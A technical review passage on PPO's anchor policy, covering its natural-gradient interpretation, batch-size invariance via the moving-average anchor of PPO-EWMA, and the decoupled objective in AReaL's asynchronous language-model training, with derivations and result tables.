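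Kakade found that in a toy problem with two states, ordinary gradient ascent spent a long time on a plateau because the policy almost stopped visiting the more rewarding state. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. It also did much better at Tetris, although in a smaller version of the game the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

The connection with PPO comes from the KL divergence. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the policies before and after is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, an approximation that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, uses to derive TRPO's update. Near the anchor, maximising PPO's KL-penalised objective therefore amounts to

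$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \Delta\theta=\frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g.$$

This is a natural gradient step of size $1/\beta$ starting from the anchor, which doesn't have to be the behaviour policy that supplied the data.

The same approximation explains why an old anchor slows learning. Hilton and colleagues compare the KL penalty to a rubber band that pulls the policy towards the anchor. If the weights move by a steady amount $v$ per gradient step and the anchor is $n$ steps old, the band has stretched by $nv$, and its pull is about $\beta nFv$. This pull balances the gradient $g$ when $v=F^{-1}g/(\beta n)$, so doubling the anchor's age halves the speed.

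These calculations are idealised because PPO takes a limited number of noisy gradient steps without fully maximising its objective, and the clipped objective has no KL term. Hilton and colleagues measured how performance depends on the choice of anchor but didn't compare PPO's updates with natural gradient steps. Their results are consistent with the natural-gradient interpretation but don't establish it.

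### The conflict with TRPO's results

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation conflicts with earlier evidence. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient on balancing a pole on a cart and on three simulated robots, a swimmer, a hopper and a walker. Their version of the natural gradient differed from TRPO only in how it set its step size. TRPO limited the average KL divergence of every update to 0.01, while the natural gradient used a fixed penalty coefficient. They tuned the natural gradient by trying step sizes a factor of three apart and keeping the best.

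Over five runs of each algorithm, the natural gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO solved all four tasks. Schulman and colleagues concluded that limiting the KL divergence was a more robust way to choose step sizes than using a fixed penalty.

Looking back, Hilton and colleagues believe the limit did better in 2015 because it was easier to tune. They think this advantage has largely gone since PPO introduced clipping and researchers began to normalise quantities such as rewards and advantages. This is plausible, because normalisation keeps the gradients on a similar scale throughout training, so one fixed setting can work for longer. None of their experiments tests this explanation, but repeating the hopper and walker comparison with modern normalisation would test it directly.

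The conflict may also be smaller than they suggest. Both algorithms in the 2015 comparison learned from fresh data and measured each step from the policy that had just collected it, so the comparison can't show whether the limit helped by keeping the policy near the data or by controlling how fast it changed. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) describes TRPO as a natural policy gradient algorithm with a "self-adaptive step size", because the two update in the same direction. TRPO's limit of 0.01 per update is a speed limit, whereas with a fixed coefficient the speed varies with the size of the gradient. The 2015 results thus fit an explanation based on speed at least as well as one based on distance.

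More generally, researchers still disagree about why PPO works. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) argues that how closely PPO keeps to a trust region depends heavily on the method used to optimise the clipped objective and less on the objective itself. This gives some support to the idea that details such as normalisation changed the outcome. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) offers an explanation for why PPO outperforms TRPO, but calls the phenomenon "not yet fully understood".

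### Small networks and simulated lag

The comparison of the three objectives is the best-supported part of the argument, but its setting is narrow. The networks were small, and the games offer only a few moves at each step, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Every sample in a batch was also equally old. In a real asynchronous system, one batch can mix data from policies of different ages, and the lag can change during training. Luo and colleagues did use real asynchronous workers, with similar results for the two coupled ratios, but didn't test the fully decoupled objective.

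Artificial staleness also saves no time, because the trainer holds back data it could have used immediately. The experiment therefore measures how much old data hurts training, but not whether an asynchronous system's faster data collection would make up for it.

These comparisons also depend on the code that creates the delay. *Probe the Harness* (2026) describes a stale-data experiment on language models in which clipping was never active in one PPO run, although the logged quantities looked consistent with a working setup. OpenAI has published the code and stored results for the 2021 experiments, with a notebook that redraws the paper's figures.

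## Batch-size invariance with a moving-average anchor

If the anchor's age controls how fast a policy can change, then batch size also affects that speed in standard PPO, because the anchor's age depends on it. A researcher who shrinks the batch to fit a machine with less memory also loosens PPO's limit on how fast the policy can change. Hilton and colleagues separated the anchor from the behaviour policy mainly to remove this side effect.

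An algorithm is batch-size invariant if changes to other hyperparameters can largely compensate for a change in batch size. With half the batch size, such an algorithm should reach about the same result after processing the same number of examples, which takes twice as many steps. No algorithm has this property perfectly, but where it holds well enough, a researcher can tune a run at one batch size and use a formula to convert the settings to another.

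### Gradient descent at small batch sizes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has this property when batches are small. Let $\hat g_1(\theta)$ and $\hat g_2(\theta)$ be the average gradients of the loss over two successive batches of $n$ examples. Two steps with learning rate $\alpha$ give

$$\theta_{t+2}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\hat g_1(\theta_t)-\alpha\,\hat g_2(\theta_{t+1}).$$

One step on both batches together, with twice the learning rate, gives

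$$\theta_{t+2}=\theta_t-2\alpha\cdot\tfrac12\big[\hat g_1(\theta_t)+\hat g_2(\theta_t)\big]=\theta_t-\alpha\,\hat g_1(\theta_t)-\alpha\,\hat g_2(\theta_t).$$

The only difference is whether the trainer computes the second gradient at $\theta_{t+1}$ or $\theta_t$. With small batches, each gradient is mostly noise. The weights take small, nearly random steps and move downhill only on average, so one step hardly changes the next gradient. This stops holding near the critical batch size, where the signal in the gradient is about as large as the noise. Beyond that point, doubling both the batch and the learning rate produces a long step in a consistent direction, and the second gradient would have been noticeably different if computed halfway along it.

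Most reinforcement-learning code uses Adam, a variant of SGD that divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. For a component with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ per example, that size in a batch of $n$ examples is $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2/n}$, or about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ when the batch is small. Dividing $n$ by four doubles the typical size, so Adam already halves the effective learning rate. SGD's rule is to divide the learning rate by four, so the researcher only has to halve Adam's step size. In general, when the batch shrinks by a factor of $c$, Adam's step size should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt c$.

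*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the same rule formally by showing that it preserves the stochastic differential equation that approximates Adam's path. Hilton and colleagues tried dividing by $c$ instead, which did clearly worse when the batch was much smaller than the default.

The square-root rule may not carry over to language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) describes pretraining a model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. The rule predicts that the largest batch needs a learning rate 32 times that of the smallest, but a factor of about 3 worked better.

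### PPO's two batch sizes

PPO has two kinds of batch. The optimisation batch is the data in one gradient step, and the iteration batch is the data collected before the trainer updates the old policy. With the 2021 defaults and 256 copies of a game, the iteration batch is 65,536 steps of play and the optimisation batch is an eighth of that, 8,192 steps. Running fewer copies shrinks both by the same factor, and Hilton and colleagues wanted to compensate for this change.

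Adam's rule handles the optimisation batch, but standard PPO has no corresponding adjustment for the iteration batch. With 256 copies and one pass over the data, the anchor stays fixed for 65,536 steps of play, so clipping at 0.2 allows a good action's probability one increase of 20% in that time. With a single copy, the trainer replaces the anchor every 256 steps. Clipping then allows 256 successive increases of 20% over the same 65,536 steps, so it puts practically no limit on the total change.

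The KL penalty also weakens. With a smaller batch, each gradient step moves the policy less, but the anchor is still at most eight steps behind, so the policy stays too close to it for the penalty to have much effect.

A smaller iteration batch also makes the behaviour policy more recent, but the stale-data experiment suggests that this matters little while the lag is short. The trainer needs to correct the anchor's age, which the decoupled objective lets it set independently of the behaviour policy's age.

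### The moving average and its adjustments

The natural anchor would be the policy from a fixed amount of play ago. With one copy of the game, though, that policy may be about 2,000 gradient steps old, and the trainer would have to store every version in between. Hilton and colleagues approximate it with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of the network's weights, which requires storing only one extra network:

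$$\theta_{\text{prox}}=\frac1w\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta_{\text{prox}}^{\,k}\,\theta_{t-k},\qquad w=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta_{\text{prox}}^{\,k}.$$

Here $\theta_{t-k}$ stands for the weights $k$ gradient steps ago, which count for less the older they are.

The resulting algorithm is PPO-EWMA. It collects data with the current weights, as PPO does. For each minibatch, the trainer runs the averaged network to get $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, computes the decoupled objective, takes a gradient step on $\theta$, and adds the new weights to the average. At the end of the iteration it copies $\theta$ into the behaviour policy, while the average carries over. To update the average without storing old weights, the trainer keeps $w$ as a running total, which starts at 1:

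$$w\leftarrow 1+\beta_{\text{prox}}w,\qquad \theta_{\text{prox}}\leftarrow\frac1w\,\theta+\Big(1-\frac1w\Big)\theta_{\text{prox}}.$$

The average age of the weights in the EWMA is its centre of mass,

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta_{\text{prox}}}-1,$$

measured in gradient steps. The default decay rate is 8/9, or about 0.889. The latest weights then count for 1/9 of the average, the previous ones for 8/81, and so on, which gives a centre of mass of 8. This equals the greatest age that an ordinary anchor reaches in one pass over eight minibatches.

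The main tests used Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a 2020 algorithm closely related to PPO. PPG alternates between a policy phase of many PPO-like iterations and an auxiliary phase, which mainly improves the network's value estimates using all the data from the policy phase. PPG-EWMA restarts the average at the beginning of each policy phase because the auxiliary phase changes the weights a lot.

Hilton and colleagues give four adjustments for dividing both batch sizes by $c$. The table applies them to the default settings.

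| Setting | Rule | 256 copies | 64 copies ($c=4$) | 1 copy ($c=256$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation batch, in steps of play | ÷ $c$ | 8,192 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Adam step size | ÷ $\sqrt c$ | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | about 0.00003 |
| Centre of mass, in gradient steps | × $c$ | 8 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Decay rate $\beta_{\text{prox}}$ | follows from the centre of mass | 0.889 | 0.970 | 0.9995 |
| Iterations used to normalise advantages | × $c$ | default | 4 × default | 256 × default |
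| Policy iterations per phase (PPG only) | × $c$ | 32 | 128 | 8,192 |

The centre of mass times the optimisation batch is 65,536 steps of play in all three columns, so the anchor's age, measured in experience, stays constant. *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023) gives a general rule that when the batch grows by a factor $\kappa$, the decay rate of a weight average should be raised to the power $\kappa$. For a batch a quarter of the size, this gives $0.889^{1/4}\approx0.971$, almost the same as the 0.970 in the table.

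A calculation based on Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, helps to explain the rule. Their method for language models replaces the frozen reference policy with a moving average, which is a different use from PPO's anchor, but in both cases a KL penalty pulls the policy towards an average of its own past weights. Take one direction in weight space with a steady gradient $g$ and Fisher information $\lambda$, and suppose the average is $m$ gradient steps old. Their equations imply that, once the gap between the weights and the average has settled, each gradient step moves the weights by

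$$\frac{\alpha g}{1+\alpha\beta\lambda m},$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Dividing the batch by four divides the learning rate $\alpha$ by four under SGD's rule. If $m$ stays the same, the term $\alpha\beta\lambda m$, which slows the policy, also falls to a quarter. Multiplying $m$ by four restores it. Each step is then exactly a quarter as long, and the trainer takes four times as many.

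Advantage normalisation needs a separate adjustment. PPO usually rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, but an estimate of the standard deviation from 256 steps of a single game is very noisy, so the estimate has to use data from more iterations.

The method also requires a small optimisation batch and only one pass over each iteration's data. When the iteration batch is tiny, several passes mean training on the same few examples several times in a row. PPO makes three passes by default in these experiments, while PPG's policy phase makes one, so the invariance test used PPG.

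### From 256 copies of a game to one

Hilton and colleagues ran PPG-EWMA with 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 copies of each of the 16 Procgen games, using three seeds. Over 100 million steps of play, the policy phases take about 12,000 gradient steps at the largest batch size and about 3 million at the smallest. If the adjustments work, the learning curves should nearly coincide.

The largest and smallest batches performed similarly, with an average final difference of 0.052 in normalised return, a score that puts the games on a common scale. Most of that came from one game, Heist, which had a gap of 0.55. No other game's gap exceeded 0.11, and the average without Heist was 0.019. Hilton and colleagues suspected Adam's two decay rates, which in theory should also change with the batch size but which they had kept fixed. Adjusting one or both didn't close the gap on Heist, which remains unexplained.

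The experiments applied the batch-size rules only partly to PPG's auxiliary phase. Shrinking its minibatches all the way preserved performance but took far too long, so they were kept larger. The result therefore applies mainly to the policy phase, where PPG most resembles PPO.

They then left out one adjustment at a time. The table shows how much each omission widened the gap in final normalised return between 256 copies and each smaller number of copies.

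| What they left out | 64 copies | 16 copies | 4 copies | 1 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam step-size adjustment | 0.046 | 0.347 | 0.621 | 0.709 |
| Advantage-normalisation adjustment | −0.014 | −0.033 | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| EWMA adjustment | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| The moving average altogether | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

Adjusting the step size mattered most by far, and training became highly unstable without it. Normalisation made a significant difference only with a single copy, mostly in games where the estimated standard deviation varied by a factor of about ten or more.

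The anchor adjustment mattered least. Its effect was statistically significant at every batch size, but was only 0.041 even at the smallest one. Ordinary PPG, with the other adjustments but no moving average, did about as well. The method is designed around the anchor's age, but these results are only weak evidence that the age matters much in practice.

The PPG results may understate the effect, however. Hilton and colleagues note that PPG is fairly robust to changes in the KL penalty, so an anchor that is much too recent does it little harm. PPG also makes only one pass over each batch, so the policy has less opportunity to move away from the anchor than it does over PPO's repeated passes.

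### The anchor's age in PPO

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing evidence for PPO by using PPO-EWMA to vary the anchor's age while keeping data collection the same. The test task had 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, each of which had to reach a goal, and the trainer made eight passes over each batch by default. Performance levelled off early when the moving average's centre of mass was too low, and the policy learned too slowly for the available data when it was too high.

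With a centre of mass of 8, no learning rate they tried matched the results of a well-chosen anchor. Their default PPO takes 256 gradient steps per batch, so its anchor is about 128 steps old on average. Making the anchor sixteen times more recent was thus enough to spoil training, whereas in the PPG test an anchor 256 times too recent, measured by the amount of play, lowered performance by 0.041.

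Beukman and colleagues also changed the centre of mass partway through training. Policies that had levelled off started improving again as soon as the anchor became older, and eventually matched policies that had used the older anchor from the start. Switching to a more recent anchor brought performance back down to the lower plateau. The low plateau therefore came from the size of the policy's updates, not from lasting damage to the network. They compare the plateau to SGD with too high a learning rate, which keeps jumping around a good solution without settling.

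Beukman and colleagues confirm that running more copies in standard PPO strengthens its limit on updates. They use this effect for longer runs, which benefit from the smaller, less noisy updates that more copies provide. In Kinetix, a set of generated physics tasks, PPO with 2,048 copies stopped improving within ten billion steps, while PPO with over a million copies kept improving up to a trillion steps. Batch-size invariance is therefore useful for reproducing a well-tuned run on different hardware, but it may not suit a much longer run. For people who want more copies only to save time, Beukman and colleagues suggest PPO-EWMA with a fixed centre of mass.

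They also found that the step-size rule is less reliable when batches grow. The most reliable approach was to keep the minibatch size and learning rate the same and take more gradient steps. Using larger minibatches and scaling the step size with the square root of the minibatch size worked in some cases, but sometimes led to instability or a lower plateau. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Hilton and colleagues only made batches smaller than their default, where the theory behind the rule is most likely to hold.

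### A small gain and its price

The moving average also helped slightly at the default batch size. Hilton and colleagues compared PPO with PPO-EWMA and PPG with PPG-EWMA, using four seeds per game. They had tuned the decay rate only for PPG and only on the first eight games, so the other eight games were a fair test. Both EWMA versions beat their baselines on all eight of these. Hilton and colleagues believe averaging makes the anchor less noisy.

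The moving-average anchor requires memory for a second policy network and an extra forward pass at each gradient step. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a forward and backward pass together. For each step of play, default PPO makes one forward pass to choose the action and three training passes, equivalent to ten forward passes in all. The anchor adds three more, or 30%. PPG does much more training per step of play, equivalent to 44 forward passes, and the anchor adds only one, or 2.3%. Total training time rose by only 19% for PPO, because running the games also takes time, and by 3% for PPG, partly because of an unnecessary pass in the code.

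For plain PPO, the gain is small relative to a 30% increase in computation. Hilton and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of ratios that PPO clips. If that share is well below 1%, the anchor is probably too recent to restrain the policy, and either a larger iteration batch or PPO-EWMA with a high decay rate should help.

### Trading the anchor's age against the penalty

A researcher could also keep the anchor recent and strengthen the KL penalty. In the formula for the speed of the weights, the KL coefficient $\beta$ and the anchor's age $m$ appear only as a product, so doubling $\beta$ should make up for halving $m$. Hilton and colleagues predicted the same from their rubber-band comparison.

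The test used one game, StarPilot, and ran PPG-EWMA with a single copy and two seeds. Over a grid of anchor ages and KL coefficients, settings with the same product of age and coefficient gave similar performance, but only over a limited range. Performance gradually got worse as the age was repeatedly halved and the coefficient doubled.

They attribute this to noise. Over $k$ gradient steps, the consistent part of the policy's movement grows in proportion to $k$, while the random part grows roughly as $\sqrt k$. The gap between the policy and an anchor a quarter as old therefore has about half the signal-to-noise ratio, and a larger coefficient amplifies the noise along with the signal. A more recent anchor is also noisier because it averages fewer sets of weights.

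Zhang and Ba's analysis suggests a second possible reason. In their model, training is stable only if, in the direction where $\lambda$ is largest, $\alpha\beta\lambda$ stays below 1 plus the decay rate. Repeatedly doubling $\beta$ eventually breaks this condition, and after that each gradient step overshoots the average by more than the one before. The StarPilot experiment doesn't show which of the two effects came first.

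The clipped objective allows a similar exchange. Beukman and colleagues found that some clipping range $\epsilon$ worked well for most reasonable anchor ages, so a narrower range can largely replace an older anchor. But clipping removes a sample's gradient only after its ratio has left the range. If a single Adam step can change a ratio by 5%, ranges of 1% and 3% have nearly the same effect. An older anchor avoids this problem, because a sample whose ratio has left the range has no gradient until the moving average catches up with the policy.

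At the other extreme, training was more stable with a recent anchor than with a very wide clipping range. Beukman and colleagues suggest that a wide range lets a few samples with large ratios dominate the gradient.

### Later uses, including language models

No one appears to have published a replication of the 256-to-1 test, though several researchers have used the algorithms. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents of many sizes with PPG-EWMA on Procgen and with PPO-EWMA on labelling handwritten digits. They didn't compare either algorithm with a version without the moving average. For Dota 2 they used ordinary PPO and changed the asynchronous system to train only on fresh data, so they had no stale data to correct for.

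Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, adapted PPO-EWMA to asynchronous training of language models that use tools and talk to simulated customers. In their system, up to three versions could separate the model that generated a token from the model in training. They replaced the 2021 rule for the decay rate with one based on this lag. For a window of $W$ versions, they aim for a centre of mass of $W/2$, which gives

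$$\beta_{\text{prox}}\approx\frac{W}{W+2}.$$

Guan and colleagues compared this moving-average anchor with a decoupled objective that used whatever weights the trainer had available. The moving average gave higher mean success on all five groups of test tasks with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gains ranged from 0.25 to 15 percentage points, but the smaller ones may be noise, because they report no spread across repeated runs.

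A third variant stored past weights and centred the clipping range on the weights that had generated each token. In this respect it is more like standard PPO than like the decoupled objective of 2021. It matched or beat the moving average in nine of the ten comparisons, which suggests that an anchor as old as the data did no harm when lags were this short. But for the larger model, it needed 76 GB of extra memory to store weights, compared with 15 GB for the moving average.

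The moving average sometimes failed badly. The trainer ignored any token whose behaviour weight fell outside a narrow band around 1, such as 0.99 to 1.01. With a decay rate of 0.9, the average lagged so far behind that almost every token eventually fell outside the band. Tightening the thresholds didn't help. With a rate of 0.75, the models learned fastest at first, but the trainer later used less than 2% of the tokens.

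Guan and colleagues fixed this by resetting the average to the current weights whenever the share of usable tokens fell below 90%. Two or three resets per run were enough. They attribute the collapse to old weights building up in the average, but at a decay rate of 0.75, weights more than 20 updates old make up only about 0.3% of it. More likely, the policy began to change faster, so even a short lag pushed many tokens outside the band. The rate of 0.75 may also have been too high from the start. If the window in their formula is the three-version limit, the formula gives 0.6. A rate of 0.75 puts the average's centre of mass three versions back, at the far edge of that window.

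## AReaL in 2025: the decoupled objective in asynchronous language-model training

Hilton and colleagues had to hold data back to make it stale. Asynchronous training of language models produces stale data as a side effect of keeping the hardware busy, which gave the decoupled objective a practical use. AReaL is an open-source training system from Ant Research and Tsinghua University, and its asynchronous version came out on 3 June 2025 (Ant Research, *AReaL*, 2025). *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the experiments.

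### Why synchronous training wastes time

Reasoning models write responses of very uneven length, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. In synchronous training, the trainer cannot start until the model has finished the longest response in the batch. In their conference slides, Fu and colleagues give the example of a batch in which most responses take 10 minutes and one takes 2 hours. A GPU that finishes after 10 minutes is then idle for 92% of the generation time.

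Adding GPUs doesn't speed up generation much. To produce one more token for each response, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for a few responses as for many. Spreading the same batch over more GPUs leaves each with fewer responses to generate at once, but each token still takes nearly as long.

Some earlier systems overlapped the two phases, generating the next batch while training on the last one. Noukhovitch and colleagues, for instance, did RLHF on responses that were one step old. This overlap saves time, but each batch still comes from a single version of the model, and training on it cannot start until its longest response is finished.

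AReaL removes this wait by putting generation and training on separate GPUs, with three quarters for generation. Rollout workers generate responses continuously. A reward service scores each finished response, for example by running unit tests on code, and puts it in a buffer. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough responses, uses each response only once, and sends the new weights to the rollout workers. A long response no longer delays the others, but the trainer may have updated the model several times by the time it receives that response.

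### The staleness bound

Without a limit, the rollout workers could run far ahead of the trainer and fill the buffer with old responses. AReaL therefore controls how many responses the workers may start. Let $B$ be the number of responses in a training batch, $i$ the current version of the model, and $N_r$ the total number of responses so far, including the new one. The controller allows a new response only if

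$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the maximum permitted staleness. The count in AReaL's source code includes responses that the workers are still writing.

Suppose a batch has four responses and $\eta=1$. At version 0, the left-hand side can be at most 1, so the workers can start eight responses. The trainer uses the first four to produce version 1 and the next four to produce version 2. The eighth response is therefore one version old when the trainer learns from it, which is the most that $\eta=1$ allows. Once version 1 exists, the workers can start responses 9 to 12.

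The general rule works the same way. If the trainer takes responses in order, response number $n$ belongs to batch $\lfloor(n-1)/B\rfloor$, counting batches from zero, and the trainer reaches that batch when the model's version number equals the batch number. The inequality keeps that version at most $\eta$ ahead of the version that started the response. With $\eta=0$, only four responses can start before the first update, so training is synchronous. With $\eta=1$, AReaL has the same lag as the systems that overlap one batch with the next.

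However, the guarantee depends on the order, and responses don't finish in order. Suppose the third of the eight responses is very long. The trainer makes its first batch from responses 1, 2, 4 and 5, its second from 6 to 9 and its third from 10 to 13. If response 3 then finishes and joins the fourth batch, its first tokens are three versions old, although $\eta$ is 1. The inequality alone limits how far the workers run ahead in total, but not the age of every token. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a response from the lag that builds up while the response waits in the buffer. Its method, which discards responses according to their effective staleness, did better than unfiltered asynchronous training on mathematics tasks and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

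A version in AReaL also covers fewer gradient steps than a version in earlier systems. In the main experiments on staleness, the trainer takes four gradient steps on each batch of 8,192 responses (16 for each of 512 prompts). A staleness of eight versions is therefore about 32 gradient steps, compared with 192 for eight iterations in the Procgen experiment and 256 for eight versions in OpenAI Five.

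### Responses written by several versions

When new weights arrive, the rollout workers interrupt unfinished responses, load the weights and continue each response from where it stopped. A response of 12,000 tokens might contain 5,000 tokens from version 7 of the weights, 4,000 from version 8 and 3,000 from version 9. On four nodes with eight GPUs each, interruption raised generation throughput by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 7 billion.

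Standard PPO assumes that one policy sampled the whole response, so the meaning of $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is not obvious when several versions of the policy generated parts of it. Fu and colleagues prove that if versions $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_k$ generated consecutive segments of one response, there is a single policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ for which the interrupted generation is equivalent to sampling the entire response from $\pi_{\text{behav}}$.

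The proof uses the fact that a language model's state is the prompt plus all the text so far. The text grows by one token at every position, so two positions never have the same state. A state in the segment from version 7 therefore can't occur again in the segment from version 8, and the following definition never assigns two distributions to one state:

$$\pi_{\text{behav}}(\cdot\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)&\text{if version } j \text{ was writing when the response reached } s,\\ \text{anything}&\text{if the response never reached } s.\end{cases}$$

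The system only has to record each token's probability under the version that sampled it, not where the version changed. Suppose version 7 sampled one token with probability 0.50 and version 8 sampled the next with probability 0.20. If the anchor gives these tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, their behaviour weights are 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

The workers also have to discard their KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and recompute it with the new weights. If they kept it, the new weights would act on results from the old ones, and the next token's distribution would match neither version's. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that avoids both the recomputation and responses that mix versions by having each generation worker finish its current minibatch before loading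 new weights. That system uses an unmodified objective, but its tests cover only small lags.

The behaviour policy in the proof is specific to one response. If version 7 began one answer to a prompt and version 8 began another, the two answers have different behaviour policies in the first state. This doesn't affect the importance weights, because each token's probability is recorded separately. But if the clipping range is centred on the behaviour policy, its centre changes partway through a response and differs between responses in the same batch.

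For mixed responses, the decoupled objective's advantage over the coupled one is that all tokens in the batch share one recent anchor. Fu and colleagues present the ability to handle mixed responses as a benefit of the decoupled objective, but the coupled objective's importance correction is equally valid if its ratio uses the same recorded probabilities.

### An anchor without a moving average

Fu and colleagues consider the moving-average anchor of PPO-EWMA too resource-intensive for large reasoning models, so they use the weights from just before each training step as the anchor instead. AReaL's code guide, *Training Algorithm*, describes the procedure. When a batch arrives, the trainer runs its current weights over all the responses once and stores the probability of every token as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. It then splits the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, keeping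 the stored probabilities fixed.

This requires no second network in memory, but it needs an extra forward pass for each batch, which later methods try to avoid.

The change also gives up batch-size invariance, because the trainer replaces the recomputed anchor at every new batch, as in standard PPO. Li lists batch-size invariance among the properties of verl's decoupled mode, which freezes a recomputed anchor in the same way. The recomputed anchor makes the clipping range independent of which workers or policy versions supplied the data, but this is a weaker property than the batch-size invariance that Hilton and colleagues tested.

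### When the recomputed anchor acts

At the first gradient step on a batch, the current weights are exactly the weights that produced the anchor. The proximal ratio is therefore 1 for every token, as at the first step of standard PPO, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

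This is a policy gradient with importance weights. If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, it recomputes the anchor before each step, so the ratio is always 1. The anchor then never restrains the policy, and any positive $\epsilon$ gives the same result.

The token in the earlier example had a probability of 0.10 under the old sampler and 0.20 under the recent policy. Suppose the trainer takes one gradient step per batch, and that step raises the probability to 0.30. Clipping can't prevent this, because the trainer computed the gradient while the probability was still 0.20, and the next batch uses 0.30 as its anchor. With several minibatches per batch, clipping can take effect from the second step onwards. If the first minibatch raises the probability to 0.25 and the second contains the token's response, the ratio to the anchor is 1.25, and clipping removes the token's gradient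 if its advantage is positive.

Even then, the policy has few steps in which to move away from its anchor. In the code guide's training loop, each response appears in only one minibatch, so only updates on other responses can change its ratio before the trainer uses it. With four minibatches, the anchor is between zero and three gradient steps old, or 1.5 on average. The default PPO in the Procgen experiments kept its anchor for 24 steps.

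*Probe the Harness* provides a direct check by using verl to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The trainer took one gradient step per batch and recomputed the anchor each time. In all 21 baseline runs with a lagging sampler, no tokens were clipped at any update. In one group of runs, the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates. Runs in this group with the recomputed anchor but no behaviour weight peaked at 73 to 74% accuracy, then fell below 30% with all three orderings of the data. Adding a behaviour weight capped at 2 gave final accuracies between 76% and 79%. Clipping had no effect in either case, so the improvement came from the behaviour weight.

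AReaL's own recipe for code generation also uses one minibatch per batch, with a maximum staleness of 16, according to the post announcing version 0.3. If the recipe uses the decoupled objective that the post describes, its anchor never restrained an update. The recipe still raised Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 65.4 to 69.1. The post includes no run of this recipe with an active anchor, so the result shows only that training can succeed without one.

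With one step per batch, replacing a clipping range centred on the behaviour policy with one centred on a recomputed anchor effectively turns clipping off. Other settings, such as the learning rate or a limit on gradient size, then have to keep the updates small, and a cap on the behaviour weight matters more. The *Algorithm Design* documentation for asyncwebrl, a training system with the same form of loss, describes a cap of 5. Tokens with a weight above the cap contribute nothing to the gradient.

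### Training time and final scores

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with its own synchronous mode and with verl, which was also synchronous in these tests. All the models were from the Qwen family and had already been trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the methods used the same hardware and the same number of training steps. The mathematics score is accuracy on AIME24, a 2024 competition, and the code score is accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

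| Model and task | Score, synchronous AReaL | Score, asynchronous AReaL | Hours, verl | Hours, synchronous AReaL | Hours, asynchronous AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 42.0 | 42.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 |
| 7B, mathematics | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| 14B, code | 56.7 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 |
| 32B, code | 61.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

The advertised speedup of up to 2.77 times is the ratio of 41.0 to 14.8 hours for the smallest model. The baseline is AReaL's synchronous mode, which was slower than verl in every case. Compared with verl, the speedup was about 2.3 times for the smallest model and 1.5 times for the largest. The training times for verl are estimates based on its measured throughput.

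The final scores in the table are nearly the same with and without asynchrony, except that the asynchronous 14B model scored slightly higher. Results on other benchmarks vary more. The asynchronous 7B model scored 47.3 on the 2025 edition of the competition, AIME25, while the synchronous one scored 50.0, and the asynchronous 14B and 32B models had slightly lower ratings on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. These differences are too small to cast much doubt on the claim that asynchronous training reached about the same quality in less than two thirds of the time.

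### The staleness ablation

The hours show that the whole system works, but not how much the decoupled objective contributes. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model at different values of $\eta$, with both the decoupled objective and standard PPO. Training lasted 250 steps of four minibatches each, or 1,000 gradient steps, with a clipping range of 0.2. Correct answers earned a reward of 5 and all others −5. They used neither a value network nor a reference policy.

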